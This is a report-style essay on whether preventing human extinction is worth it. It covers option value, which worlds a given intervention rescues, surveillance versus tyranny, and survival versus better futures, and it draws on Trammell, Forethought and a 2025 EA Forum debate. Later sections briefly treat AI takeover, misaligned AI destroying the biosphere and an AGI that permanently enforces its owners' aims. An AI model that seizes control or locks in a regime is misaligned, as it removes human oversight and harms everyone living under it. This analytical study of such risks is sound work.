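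Philosophers can use such evidence to learn which intuitions are widely shared and which depend on how the question is asked, but not which are correct. The people devoted to reducing existential risk gave Parfit's answer almost unanimously, but they had joined that cause partly because they already agreed with him.

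## Whether survival preserves the option to decide later

Someone who cannot tell whether the future with people would be better than the world without them may still have a reason to prefer survival. Extinction is permanent, while survivors who learned that their future would be bad could still do something about it. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. MacAskill (2014) writes in *Normative Uncertainty* that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of having a much smaller population. Bostrom (2013) similarly argued that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognize what is valuable and act on it, which requires surviving.

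*Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (Rozendal 2019) sets out three conditions under which an option is valuable. We must be uncertain whether we will want the thing later, losing it must be irreversible or hard to reverse, and we must be able to choose later with better information. Human civilization clearly meets the first condition and mostly meets the second. Another intelligent species might evolve after our extinction, but nobody could bring that about in response to new evidence. The dispute is about whether we could choose later with better information.

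### A tree with two branches

Suppose survival leads either to a good future worth +10 or to a bad one worth −10, and extinction now would leave a world worth zero. Let p be the probability of the good future. Let q be the probability that, if the future is bad, survivors recognize this in time and stop it, which brings its value back to zero. The expected value of survival is then

F = 10p − 10(1 − p)(1 − q)

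| q | F if p = 0.8 | F if p = 0.5 | F if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.1 | +6.2 | +0.5 | −5.2 |
| 0.5 | +7 | +2.5 | −2 |
| 0.9 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| 1 | +8 | +5 | +2 |

At even odds, F is 5q, so survival is better than extinction for any q above zero. Someone with no idea how the future will go therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of q to prefer survival. The option adds little for an optimist, because a bad future is less likely. It adds more for a pessimist who puts p at 0.2, but that pessimist prefers survival only if q is above 0.75, and people who expect the future to go badly seldom think survivors would be that likely to stop it.

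Survivors might also end a good future by mistake. Rozendal notes that a small group of ambitious people could cause extinction even when the future looked overwhelmingly positive. If a good future ends this way with probability r, then F at even odds is 5(q − r), so the option helps only if survivors are more likely to end bad futures than good ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the narrower option of deciding against settling space. They think this option is very unlikely to do harm, because it would do so only if survivors held back on moral grounds when we, after reflection, would have wanted them to go ahead.

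They also point out that a perfect estimate of F would already include option value, because F averages over everything survivors might do, including stopping. Adding option value to an estimate that already allows for future people changing course would count it twice.

### Who could stop a bad future

To refrain, for good reasons, from settling space, future people would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and the will to act on moral grounds against strong economic incentives. They would also have to coordinate well enough that no group launched ships on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that failing to meet any one of these conditions is enough to lose the option. Factory farming, for example, shows that people can recognize a harm without stopping it. If there were four conditions, and survivors had an independent 50 percent chance of meeting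 each, q would be about 6 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that the agents most likely to stop a bad future are the least likely to create one. People who would choose not to settle the galaxy for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well. Indifferent or malicious agents would go ahead anyway, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such agents to cause most of the harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we are evenly divided between a view that focuses on preventing bad things and a balanced view that also values creating good ones. We also think it equally likely that future agents will be indifferent to what we value or will have exactly the values we would have after reflection. The value of settling space in each case is:

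| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| The view focused on preventing bad things is right | −100 | −10 |
| The balanced view is right | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents would hold back if the first view were right, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25. Nobody stops the other two bad futures. The three bad futures are equally likely, so q is one third, but stopping that one avoids only 10 of the 115 units of harm. The two-branch tree doesn't show this difference because it assigns the same value to every bad future. If survivors could stop all three, the average would be +25.

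Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations. In their model, the option to decide later was worth 0.07 when the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. That is small compared with the range, but it would be enough to favour survival if the best estimate of the future's value were otherwise zero.

Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by sorting futures according to whether people could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. The option exists only when both are true. Such a society would be wise, powerful and coordinated, so its future would probably be good. Rozendal allows for a few exceptions. A wise society might discover that the world would go better without it, or a small group of altruists might be able to end humanity without risking something worse. Even then, ending humanity would make sense only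 if they had no other way to improve the future.

This objection shows that q is probably low in the worst futures, not that it is zero everywhere. How much the objection matters depends on why one doubts that the future will be good. If the doubt is moral, for example because one might accept a suffering-focused view after more reflection, better-informed successors may be able to resolve it. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that leaving the decision to future people achieves nothing if one doubts that they will be altruistic at all.

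Some bad futures could also result from mistakes. A kind society might run billions of digital workers without realizing that they suffer. If it found out, it would probably redesign them instead of ending itself. In the tree, a repair that turned a −10 future into a +10 future would be worth twice as much as ending that future, and F at even odds would be 10q instead of 5q. The option value argument is therefore stronger when the option is to correct mistakes than when it is to go extinct. But the ability to correct mistakes is also one of the reasons to expect future agents to do well, so one's estimate of p may already include it.

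### What would keep the choice open

Humanity can survive and still lose the option to decide later. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, uses the term *lock-in* for a civilization's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. For example, lock-in could happen if someone gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, the task of enforcing a constitution forever. The system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload its original version to check that its goals had not changed.

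A dictator would not need this technology at the start. He might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then get AGI. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could make sure he never heard them. In such a future, q would be close to zero, even if most of the population could see that things had gone wrong.

Settling space could also close the option. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because they are far apart and hard to target. The first groups to claim them might then keep both the systems and the values they had at the time indefinitely. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about s-risks, adds that if people settle space before reflecting on morality together, the distances could make it very hard for the resulting civilizations to coordinate.

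*Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to postpone such decisions. Major treaties, especially on digital minds and space resources, could expire unless governments renewed them. Governments could temporarily ban settling space or acquiring resources there, or slow AGI development through international agreements. More people could take part in moral discussion before anything becomes permanent.

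The paper also recommends distributing power, which could raise or lower q. If many groups hold power, someone is more likely to notice a mistake, and no single ruler can make it permanent. But stopping space settlement requires every group to hold back. If ten groups each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35 percent. A world government could solve that problem, but the outcome would then depend on its judgement.

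The tree can also show whether it is better to work on q or on survival itself. Suppose the probability of survival, S, is 80 percent, a good future has a 50 percent chance, and q is 0.1, so that F is 0.5. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the expected value of the world. Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.05 to F, which adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the expected value of the world, eight times as much. If a good future has an 80 percent chance instead, F is 6.2, and raising S by one percentage point adds about four times as much as raising q by the same amount.

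People who favour survival mainly because of its option value have more reason to make bad futures stoppable than to make survival more likely, if both are equally easy. A 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that some effort should go into improving the futures in which humanity survives, but does not recommend raising extinction risk.

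### Whose judgement the survivors would follow

Even wise survivors would decide whether to continue according to their own moral views. If a future held 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, survivors who accepted the total view would continue, while someone who counted suffering ten times as much would want them to stop. The option to decide later doesn't protect that person if the survivors hold the total view, even if they are intelligent, altruistic and well coordinated.

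For this reason, a commenter on the 2023 post objects that keeping humanity's options open is very different from keeping one's own open. Humans in control of the future might accept enormous risks of suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or harshly punish people they condemn. Time to reflect doesn't guarantee good decisions either, since the paperclip AI might use it to decide whether its paperclips should be green or blue.

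The total view faces the same problem in reverse. Survivors who adopted a high critical level might end a future full of lives barely worth living, even though the total view counts that future as good. So r could be above zero without anyone being malicious. Still, the argument fits the total view fairly well, since extinction now could lose an enormous amount of good, while survivors who stopped a bad future early would prevent most of the harm.

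For someone certain that only suffering matters, the option to stop cannot make survival better than extinction. The good future then counts as zero at best, so in the tree

F = −10(1 − p)(1 − q)

F is never above zero, and it equals zero only if survivors are certain to stop every bad future. Someone with this view could still prefer survival because extinction would leave behind suffering animals or a worse successor, but the useful option would then be the option to help those beings rather than the option to stop.

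The argument therefore appeals mainly to people who are unsure which of these views is right. Lukas Gloor, in a passage quoted in the forum post, describes a version on which even a 1 to 20 percent credence in views that give great weight to creating happiness is enough to make reducing extinction risk a top priority. On this version, later generations can decide not to settle space if suffering-focused views prove right. Gloor objects that this plan follows suffering-focused morality only when careful altruists control the future, which is when it is least needed. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people have control.

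He still thinks option value makes averting extinction considerably more important, at least for people with reasonably large credence in the happiness-focused views. Later generations may learn something that changes what suffering-focused views recommend. The moral views they settle on may also be a sign of how the future will go, because people who come to value happiness highly will probably create more of it.

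People who value humanity for its own sake would not want extinction to be among survivors' options, since ending humanity would itself be a loss. They would prefer survivors to stay on Earth or limit their numbers. Those choices are also easier to reverse if they prove mistaken.

Reversibility matters because, if our uncertainty is a reason not to go extinct now, later generations who are still uncertain will have the same reason, and they may keep postponing a decision that would have been right. Rozendal doubts that moral uncertainty will end soon, since every known theory about populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable. Doing nothing until people agree also takes a side, because if the risk of extinction is significant and nobody reduces it, extinction will eventually happen, which some of the competing theories favour.

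## How the way extinction is averted changes the futures that survive

So far, this report has mostly given the future with people a single expected value, F, however people survive. But deflecting an asteroid and preventing a nuclear war would rescue different worlds, and some precautions would change how people live even if no disaster was coming. The formula from the first section, ΔV ≈ (F − B)·ΔS + S·ΔF, covers both effects if the F in (F − B)·ΔS is the value of the rescued worlds and ΔF is the change in value of the worlds where people would have survived anyway.

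### Which worlds a measure rescues

Trammell (2018) argues in *Which World Gets Saved* that the value of the future, given that we narrowly avert a disaster, depends on which disaster it was. He imagines two hypotheses about human psychology. On one, violence keeps declining until humanity is permanently at peace. On the other, some impulsiveness and anger always remain and repeatedly lead to mass torture and world wars. If the future is very good on the peaceful hypothesis and very bad on the violent one, a war that kills everyone is more likely to happen where the future would be very bad, and it would prevent that future.

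Trammell gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much the cause of extinction can matter. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that human nature is peaceful, which would make the future worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that it is violent, which would make the future worth −20. Extinction is worth zero. The expected value of the future is then +1. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, so removing a 10 percent risk of extinction by asteroid adds 0.1 to the expected value.

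Now suppose the danger is war, with a risk of 5 percent if human nature is peaceful and 50 percent if it is violent. If that risk is removed, the additional peaceful worlds that survive add 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35 to expected value, and the additional violent ones subtract 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3, for a net change of −2.65. Preventing war is harmful in this example, even though the average future is good and preventing asteroid strikes is beneficial.

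This doesn't require anyone to discover that a war was coming. If r is the risk that a measure removes in each possible world and v is the value of that world's future, the gain is

average of r·v = (average r)·(average v) + covariance of r and v

The covariance between extinction risk and the value of the future is negative when the risk is higher in worlds with worse futures. For the asteroid it is zero. For the war, multiplying the average risk of 0.185 by the average value of +1 would give a gain of 0.185, but adding the covariance of −2.835 turns this into a loss of 2.65.

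The reversal happens easily in this example because the average future is barely good. Preventing war is harmful if war is more than about 1.17 times as likely in the violent world as in the peaceful one. If the violent future were worth +2 instead of −20, preventing either danger would be good, but removing a percentage point of extinction risk from asteroids would be worth 0.076, compared with 0.035 for war. So, as Trammell points out, even someone who expects every surviving future to be good has a reason to prefer some measures to others.

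The risk of war also changes the value of other measures. If the world faces both war and an asteroid, and nobody prevents the war, half of the violent worlds destroy themselves. The worlds that survive are better on average, so asteroid defence is worth 0.365 instead of 0.1.

One reader replied that we probably don't need to think much about which world we are saving, because the long-run value of the future mostly follows from general considerations, such as agents' usual tendency to seek what makes them happier. If that is right, v varies little from one world to another and the covariance is small. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might show this, but thought somebody should do the analysis before anyone relies on that conclusion.

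Lukas Gloor wrote in a later comment that he often used Trammell's reasoning but was not sure it ever gave him a useful conclusion. He suspected that the argument undermines itself, since it matters most when we are very uncertain about the future, and that uncertainty makes it hard to have much impact. This is a fair warning about using the argument to choose between similar projects, but it is less of a problem when two dangers differ as plainly as an asteroid and a war of conquest.

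### Accidents and attackers

Trammell suggests that someone who accepts his example might support asteroid defence but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear danger. A reader objected that much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which aren't evidence of a violent future. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A war that began that way would have shown that the system was faulty, and perhaps that keeping missiles ready to launch was reckless, but little about whether people are cruel.

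The two-world example can separate these cases. The risks below are again invented.

| Danger removed | Risk if peaceful | Risk if violent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 10% | 10% | +0.10 |
| Accidental war | 5% | 5% | +0.05 |
| Deliberate war | 0% | 45% | −2.70 |
| Both kinds of war | 5% | 50% | −2.65 |
| Pandemic released by a lone attacker | 6% | 7% | 0.00 |

Better warning systems are therefore much like asteroid defence, while a treaty that holds back aggressors mostly saves violent worlds. Trammell conceded that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work should reduce the risk of accidents, and so may not differ much from asteroid defence. He added that as long as some of the work aims to prevent deliberate war, it still disproportionately saves violent worlds.

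Pandemics are harder to classify, since one could start naturally, with a laboratory leak, or with an attack. Another reader noted that if a defence against bioterrorism prevented extinction, we would learn that somebody was willing and able to kill everyone. It might then be better to look for defences that work against such people whatever technology they use, instead of ones designed for today's biology.

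But a single attacker is weak evidence about what everyone else is like. Whether anyone tries to kill humanity depends on the most extreme few among billions, while the quality of the future depends more on what ordinary people and their rulers want. A kind society with a few murderous members could face nearly the same risk as a cruel one, which is why the lone attacker's risks in the table are so close. Someone worried about rescuing bad worlds should therefore find preventing pandemics safer than preventing deliberate war. If the attacker were a government with wide public support, the comparison would be closer to the one for war.

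The value of preventing a war also depends on how it is prevented. Suppose a campaign turns a tenth of the violent worlds into peaceful ones, lowering their risk of war from 50 to 5 percent and making their future worth +10. This adds 0.585 to expected value. If military deterrence instead stops wars in a tenth of the violent worlds without changing their inhabitants, it subtracts 0.3. Trammell makes a similar point about efforts to widen people's moral concern. These would lower the risk of extinction only by making people kinder, so they would tend to save good worlds.

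He leaves open whether our own decision to prevent extinction should count as evidence about which world we live in. It should under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. If it does count, people's efforts to protect humanity may be a sign that human nature is fairly good.

### Changing worlds that would have survived anyway

Selection concerns the few worlds that a measure rescues, but a measure can also have side effects on the worlds that would have survived without it. In the first section's example, a small fall in F cancelled a gain in safety. A slightly larger fall makes the measure harmful. If S is 0.80, F is 10 and extinction is worth zero, raising S to 0.81 while lowering F by 0.2 reduces the expected value of the future from 8 to about 7.94.

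The largest loss d that the gain in safety can make up for satisfies (S + ΔS)(F − d) = S·F, which gives

d = F·ΔS/(S + ΔS)

Here d is 10 × 0.01/0.81, or about 0.12, which is 1.2 percent of F. The tolerable loss is small because the side effect reduces the value of every surviving world, while the intervention saves only one world in a hundred. In a more dangerous world, the same one-point gain would make up for a larger loss, 2 percent if S were 0.5 and nearly 5 percent if S were 0.2.

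If the world left after extinction has value B, F − B replaces F in the formula for d. If B is 5, the tolerable loss falls to about 0.06. If B is −10, perhaps because animals would suffer without people to help them, it rises to about 0.25.

The usual ways of averting extinction have very different side effects. Tracking asteroids changes almost nothing else about society, so ΔF is close to zero. Detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines quickly would also protect people against ordinary diseases, and a treaty between nuclear powers could make later cooperation easier, so ΔF is probably slightly positive in these cases. On the numbers above, a rise in F of 0.12 would be worth about as much as the extra percentage point of safety.

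### Surveillance

Global surveillance might greatly reduce the risk of extinction while making the surviving futures much worse. The case for it comes from Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Bostrom suggests that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless people first left the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop dangerous individuals or one another. For example, biological tools might become so simple that anyone with basic training could kill millions. Making such a world safe would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom offers the hypothesis as a way to weigh the risks and benefits of ubiquitous surveillance, or of a world order with a single dominant power.

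A dictator would also want the capacities that help avert extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan has warned that a world government, which some people propose as a protection against extinction, would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with.

The formula for d gives the largest risk of tyranny worth accepting. Suppose a future without tyranny is worth +10 and extinction is worth zero. Suppose also that surveillance raises S from 0.80 to 0.81 in an ordinary world and from 0.50 to 0.90 in a vulnerable one.

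| Value of a permanent tyranny | Acceptable increase in the chance of tyranny, ordinary world | Acceptable increase, vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 1.2 points | 44 points |
| −10 | 0.6 points | 22 points |

Someone who thinks the world is vulnerable could therefore accept surveillance that would be plainly reckless in an ordinary world. The argument depends on how many people would try to kill everyone and how easily they could do it. According to one reader's summary, Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that very few people have carried out terrorism alone, although one person could do great harm with poison in a pharmacy or a car in a city. Émile Torres, who has surveyed people who wished for the death of humanity, argues that technology is making it easier for individuals and small groups to cause havoc. Pinker's evidence shows that lone attackers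 are rare, but that wouldn't make us safe if each of them could kill millions.

Even in a vulnerable world, the value of surveillance depends on what other protections could achieve. If vaccines, filtered air and controls on dangerous materials would raise S from 0.50 to 0.85, surveillance would add only five more points. The acceptable increase in the chance of a tyranny worth −10 would then fall from 22 points to about 3.

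### Catastrophes that stop short of extinction

A measure may also succeed only partly. A vaccine that arrives late, for instance, might save a few million people after everyone else has died. Let h be the share of rescued worlds that come through badly damaged, and C the expected value of a damaged world. If the measure has no side effects on other worlds, then

ΔV = ΔS·[(1 − h)·F + h·C − B]

With F at 10 and B at zero, a measure becomes harmful if C falls below the following values:

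| Share of rescued worlds that are damaged | C at which the measure does no good |
|---|---|
| 10% | −90 |
| 50% | −10 |
| 90% | −1.1 |
| 100% | 0 |

If most worlds saved from extinction are undamaged, the damaged ones would have to be extremely bad to matter in the overall assessment. Underground refuges and food stores for survivors, by contrast, make a difference only after a collapse. If only outcomes count, whether they are worth building depends almost entirely on whether a collapsed civilization would recover and what it would be like.

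Trammell treats a war that leaves people in the Stone Age forever as equivalent to extinction, because it would bring the value of future civilization to roughly zero. If survivors recover, they might do better or worse than we would have. One commenter on his post recalled an argument, which he associated with the risk researcher Seth Baum, that it may be better for a violent civilization to destroy itself early, before it has weapons that could kill the whole species, if recovery is quick. This makes sense if violence comes from institutions, because survivors would build new ones, but not if it comes from human nature, as in Trammell's example, because the new civilization would be just as violent.

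The same commenter asked whether a society recovering from a biological attack would be more or less likely to build a great future, and doubted that more than a few days' study of the question would be worthwhile. A near miss that kills nobody is easier to assess. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. A scare can therefore leave people somewhat safer. After a catastrophe that nearly causes extinction, survivors may have to fight over food.

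Preventing a catastrophe also prevents the versions of it that would leave survivors. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 9 percent chance of causing a collapse after which the future is worth 2 instead of 10. In expected value, a measure that halves both risks gains 0.05 from preventing extinction and 0.36 from preventing collapse. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Peter Wildeford said that killing everyone is very hard and that much practical work addresses a wide variety of threats. Such work can be well worth doing even if the value of preventing extinction alone is uncertain, as long as collapse would make the future worse.

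### Aligning AI and delaying it

*Alignment* research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Worlds in which it prevents a takeover are likely to be ones where developers were careless, which suggests that their futures will be worse than average. Forethought describes a possible exception, in which computers can in principle get much more intelligence out of each calculation than they do now. Powerful AI may then arrive suddenly, which makes a takeover more likely, but computers could also produce more of whatever is valuable. Suppose the high-efficiency world has a 30 percent takeover risk and a future worth 20, the low-efficiency world has a 10 percent risk and a future worth 8, and the two are equally likely. The average future is worth 14, but the average future that alignment work rescues is worth 17. Forethought thinks the argument that rescued worlds are worse is stronger,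 but calls the matter debatable.

Gloor adds that alignment research makes the most difference if alignment is neither too easy nor too hard. In that case, some developers would build misaligned AI if the research weren't done, so he suggests combining it with efforts to make developers take safety seriously and to keep careful developers in the lead.

Partial success at alignment might be especially dangerous. The commenter who mentioned Baum expected Trammell's argument to favour less emphasis on approaches that risk creating "almost aligned" AI. An AI that cares about keeping people alive but has a distorted idea of what is good for them could produce a worse future than one with no interest in people. By the figures in the table above, if one rescued world in ten went wrong this way, its value would have to be below −90 for alignment work to be bad overall. A value that low is unlikely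 if happiness and suffering have equal weight, but much more likely on views that give extreme suffering a large weight.

Even fully successful alignment could lead to a bad future, because an AI that does what its owners intend will also carry out their harmful aims. In the discussion thread, one commenter said that recent progress suggested alignment would be easy, but that governments or corporations might use obedient AI to lock humanity into a dystopia. Alignment work is still valuable in that case if the alternative is extinction and most owners would be tolerable, but its value then depends as much on politics as on engineering.

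Delaying AI would allow more time for work on all of these problems, but a ban would need enforcement, possibly by the kind of powerful authority that makes surveillance dangerous. How much of that risk to accept depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Greg Colbourn, an advocate for a global moratorium, wrote in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) that without one, misaligned AI is about 90 percent likely to wipe out the biosphere this century. Someone who expected a moratorium to raise S from 0.1 to 0.6 should accept a loss of up to 83 percent of F, while someone who expected it to raise S from 0.95 to 0.98 should accept a loss of only about 3 percent. People who seem to disagree about the dangers of enforcement may therefore disagree mainly about the danger of AI.

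### Survival against improvement

Since measures affect S and F differently, one can ask which is the better target. Forethought's formula, S × F, comes from a longer one that also includes the probability of surviving later centuries. Forethought assumes that nothing we do now changes that probability, so it multiplies the value of every option equally and can be left out.

Trammell's argument casts some doubt on this step, because a world that needed saving once is probably more likely to need saving again. If a rescued world had a 50 percent chance of lasting and an ordinary one 90 percent, averting extinction would be worth about 44 percent less than the model implies. Forethought's own example of well-run and badly run worlds already reduces the benefit fivefold. MacAskill credits the point about rescued worlds to Trammell and notes that improving the future needs no similar discount,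 since there is little reason to think that the worlds people manage to improve are especially likely to end.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, compares what we would gain by solving each problem completely. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1 of the best feasible future, guaranteeing survival would add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as eliminating every threat to survival. In general, the ratio is

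S·(1 − F)/[F·(1 − S)]

It is about 1.9 if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, and about 9,800 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. It is exactly 1 when S and F are equal. They could be equal if value has an upper limit, so that a free and peaceful civilization confined to the solar system would already be close to the best possible.

Forethought also guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on S, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same effort solves less of the problem. These two guesses roughly cancel, so with a size ratio of about 100, which Forethought thinks is the right order of magnitude, work on F would be about 100 times better. Yet MacAskill's doubts about tractability lead him to conclude only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value. Multiplying the extremes of all three estimates makes work on F anywhere from a fifth as good as work on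 S to about 98,000 times as good. The model is a good reason not to assume that survival always comes first, but it cannot establish how much effort each should get.

The argument that improving the future is more neglected than preventing extinction rests on how badly people want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them. MacAskill expects people to act on some of this desire as the dangers become more obvious, whereas few people care how a distant civilization uses other star systems. In the symposium, Tremlett replied that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs and that it makes little sense outside them. He is probably right about the exact sum, but the weaker claim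 that most people care more about not dying than about distant star systems hardly depends on it.

The case for improving the future also holds when F is no greater than B, because S·ΔF is positive whenever ΔF is, even if the average surviving future is bad. Someone who can't tell whether survival is better than extinction can still prefer a future with less cruelty in it. In the discussion thread, zdgroff gave this as a reason to favour such work, saying that the value of the future seemed positive but not robustly so, while improving it, if possible, seemed more robustly good.

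### The 2025 debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum debated whether reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better, on the margin, than increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users to place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or the next funder without a preference.

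The wording of the statement debated in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* caused trouble because "our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and went on to build its own civilization, that would count as survival. MacAskill warned that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, even if its aim was to stop AI from killing everyone. He expected few people who understood the statement to vote for it.

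Under this definition, extinction is also much less likely. Moorhouse put its probability this century well below 1 percent, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill preferred to count any event after which intelligent life would never return, and estimated 1 to 5 percent. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, because other animals would probably never evolve a technological culture like ours. Forethought thinks other animals more likely than not would evolve one if only humans died out.

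Some voters ignored the definition, and Tremlett considered changing it so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question, and that people who disagreed about what has value would then disagree about what counts as extinction. *Best of*, the forum's round-up of the week, shows the final vote as an image, with no tally in the text. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because voters were answering different questions.

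Many commenters favoured survival because they doubted that anyone could improve the distant future, including some who thought improving it was more important. Mogensen's concern was that later events may undo changes in values and institutions, whereas extinction is permanent. The main exception would be some kind of lock-in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that people today can affect it indirectly. For example, early decisions about the rights of digital minds might shape a later, permanent settlement. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much and that the answer depended on the definition of lock-in.

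Tremlett favoured survival partly because he distrusted his own idea of a good future. He thought that a future he would have found unobjectionable had he lived a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, and that more moral views support reducing extinction risk than support any particular plan for improving the world. Kenneth Diao replied that if our ideas of a good future are so unreliable, we have little reason to expect the surviving future to be good, and so little reason to avert extinction. Diao's reply overstates the problem, because people can be bad at designing the future and still good at correcting it once they live in it. But whether they correct it depends on what the survivors are like, and reducing extinction risk does not by itself change that.

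Others thought the future was probably bad. John Salter considered it negative on its current course and thought reducing extinction risk would only make things worse. When Colbourn asked why he did not work to increase the risk, he said that would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing. Michael St Jules pointed out that trying to persuade people not to work on survival would not break any such rule.

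In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva thought the debate was a mistake, since few interventions clearly affect only survival or only the value of the futures that survive, and publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate allies. The formula for ΔV supports the first point. With S at 0.8 and F at 10, a project that raises S by half a percentage point and F by 0.1 gains about 0.13, while one that raises S alone by a full point gains 0.10. But the distinction is useful for measures that raise S and lower F, as global surveillance might, because someone who looked only at survival would miss the fall in F.

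Since the debate, Forethought's argument has persuaded at least one writer. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reports that *Better Futures* dramatically changed his mind about the best thing to do, though he now works for Forethought. One objection is that people can secure survival now and improve the future later. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter accepts this only if problems that can wait will also get enough attention later, and considers the argument for postponing them generally overstated. Postponement is most reasonable for problems that will stay open for centuries, such as what art a civilization should make. It is much riskier for decisions that AI or the first settlers of space might make permanent within decades. Improving those decisions is as urgent as preventing extinction, but Forethought warns that such work may take years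 to have an effect and is more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

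## Aversion to risk and the worst futures

The comparisons of F and B so far have used expected values, which treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a good worth 1,000 as equal to a certain good worth 1. Many people would prefer the certain good, and the outcome of extinction seems more certain than the outcome of survival. Mogensen notes that if people died out, the brightening Sun would eventually end all suffering on Earth, which limits how badly things could go. Survivors could spread suffering much further, and s-risks are the worst of the futures they might bring about. So someone who accepts the total view and agrees that F is greater than B might still prefer extinction because survival is riskier.

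### Weighting outcomes by their rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an influential theory of choice that allows for risk aversion. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this attitude with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational.

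*Risk-weighted expected value* starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that each better outcome would bring, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best are v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, then

REV = v₁ + r(P₂)·(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)·(v₃ − v₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, and so on. The *risk function* r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) is just p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², the uncertain reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, well below 49. A function pᵏ is risk-averse whenever the exponent k is above 1, and an exponent of 1.03 is already enough to make the birdwatcher choose the sure 49.

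Risk-weighting gives a bad outcome extra weight only because it ranks below other possible outcomes, not because it contains suffering. A future certain to contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is therefore worth 60 under any risk function.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies this theory to a simple model that counts only human happiness and suffering. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. In the best future, ten billion people live at that level for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number of people live in misery for the same length of time.

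| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹⁹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁻² | 10⁴ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | about 0.99 | 10¹¹ |
| Long and happy | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁹ |

Pettigrew grants people who want to protect the long-term future the assumption that a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. On that assumption, the expected value of humanity's future is about 10¹⁴ units if it survives the century and 10⁴ if it goes extinct. A donation that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would add about a billion units.

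Now let r(p) be p². Given survival, the probabilities of the two extreme futures rise slightly, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, and the risk-weighted value of survival is

−10¹⁹ + (1 − 1.01 × 10⁻⁷)²·(10¹⁹ + 10¹¹) + (1.01 × 10⁻⁵)²·(10¹⁹ − 10¹¹) ≈ −1.9 × 10¹²

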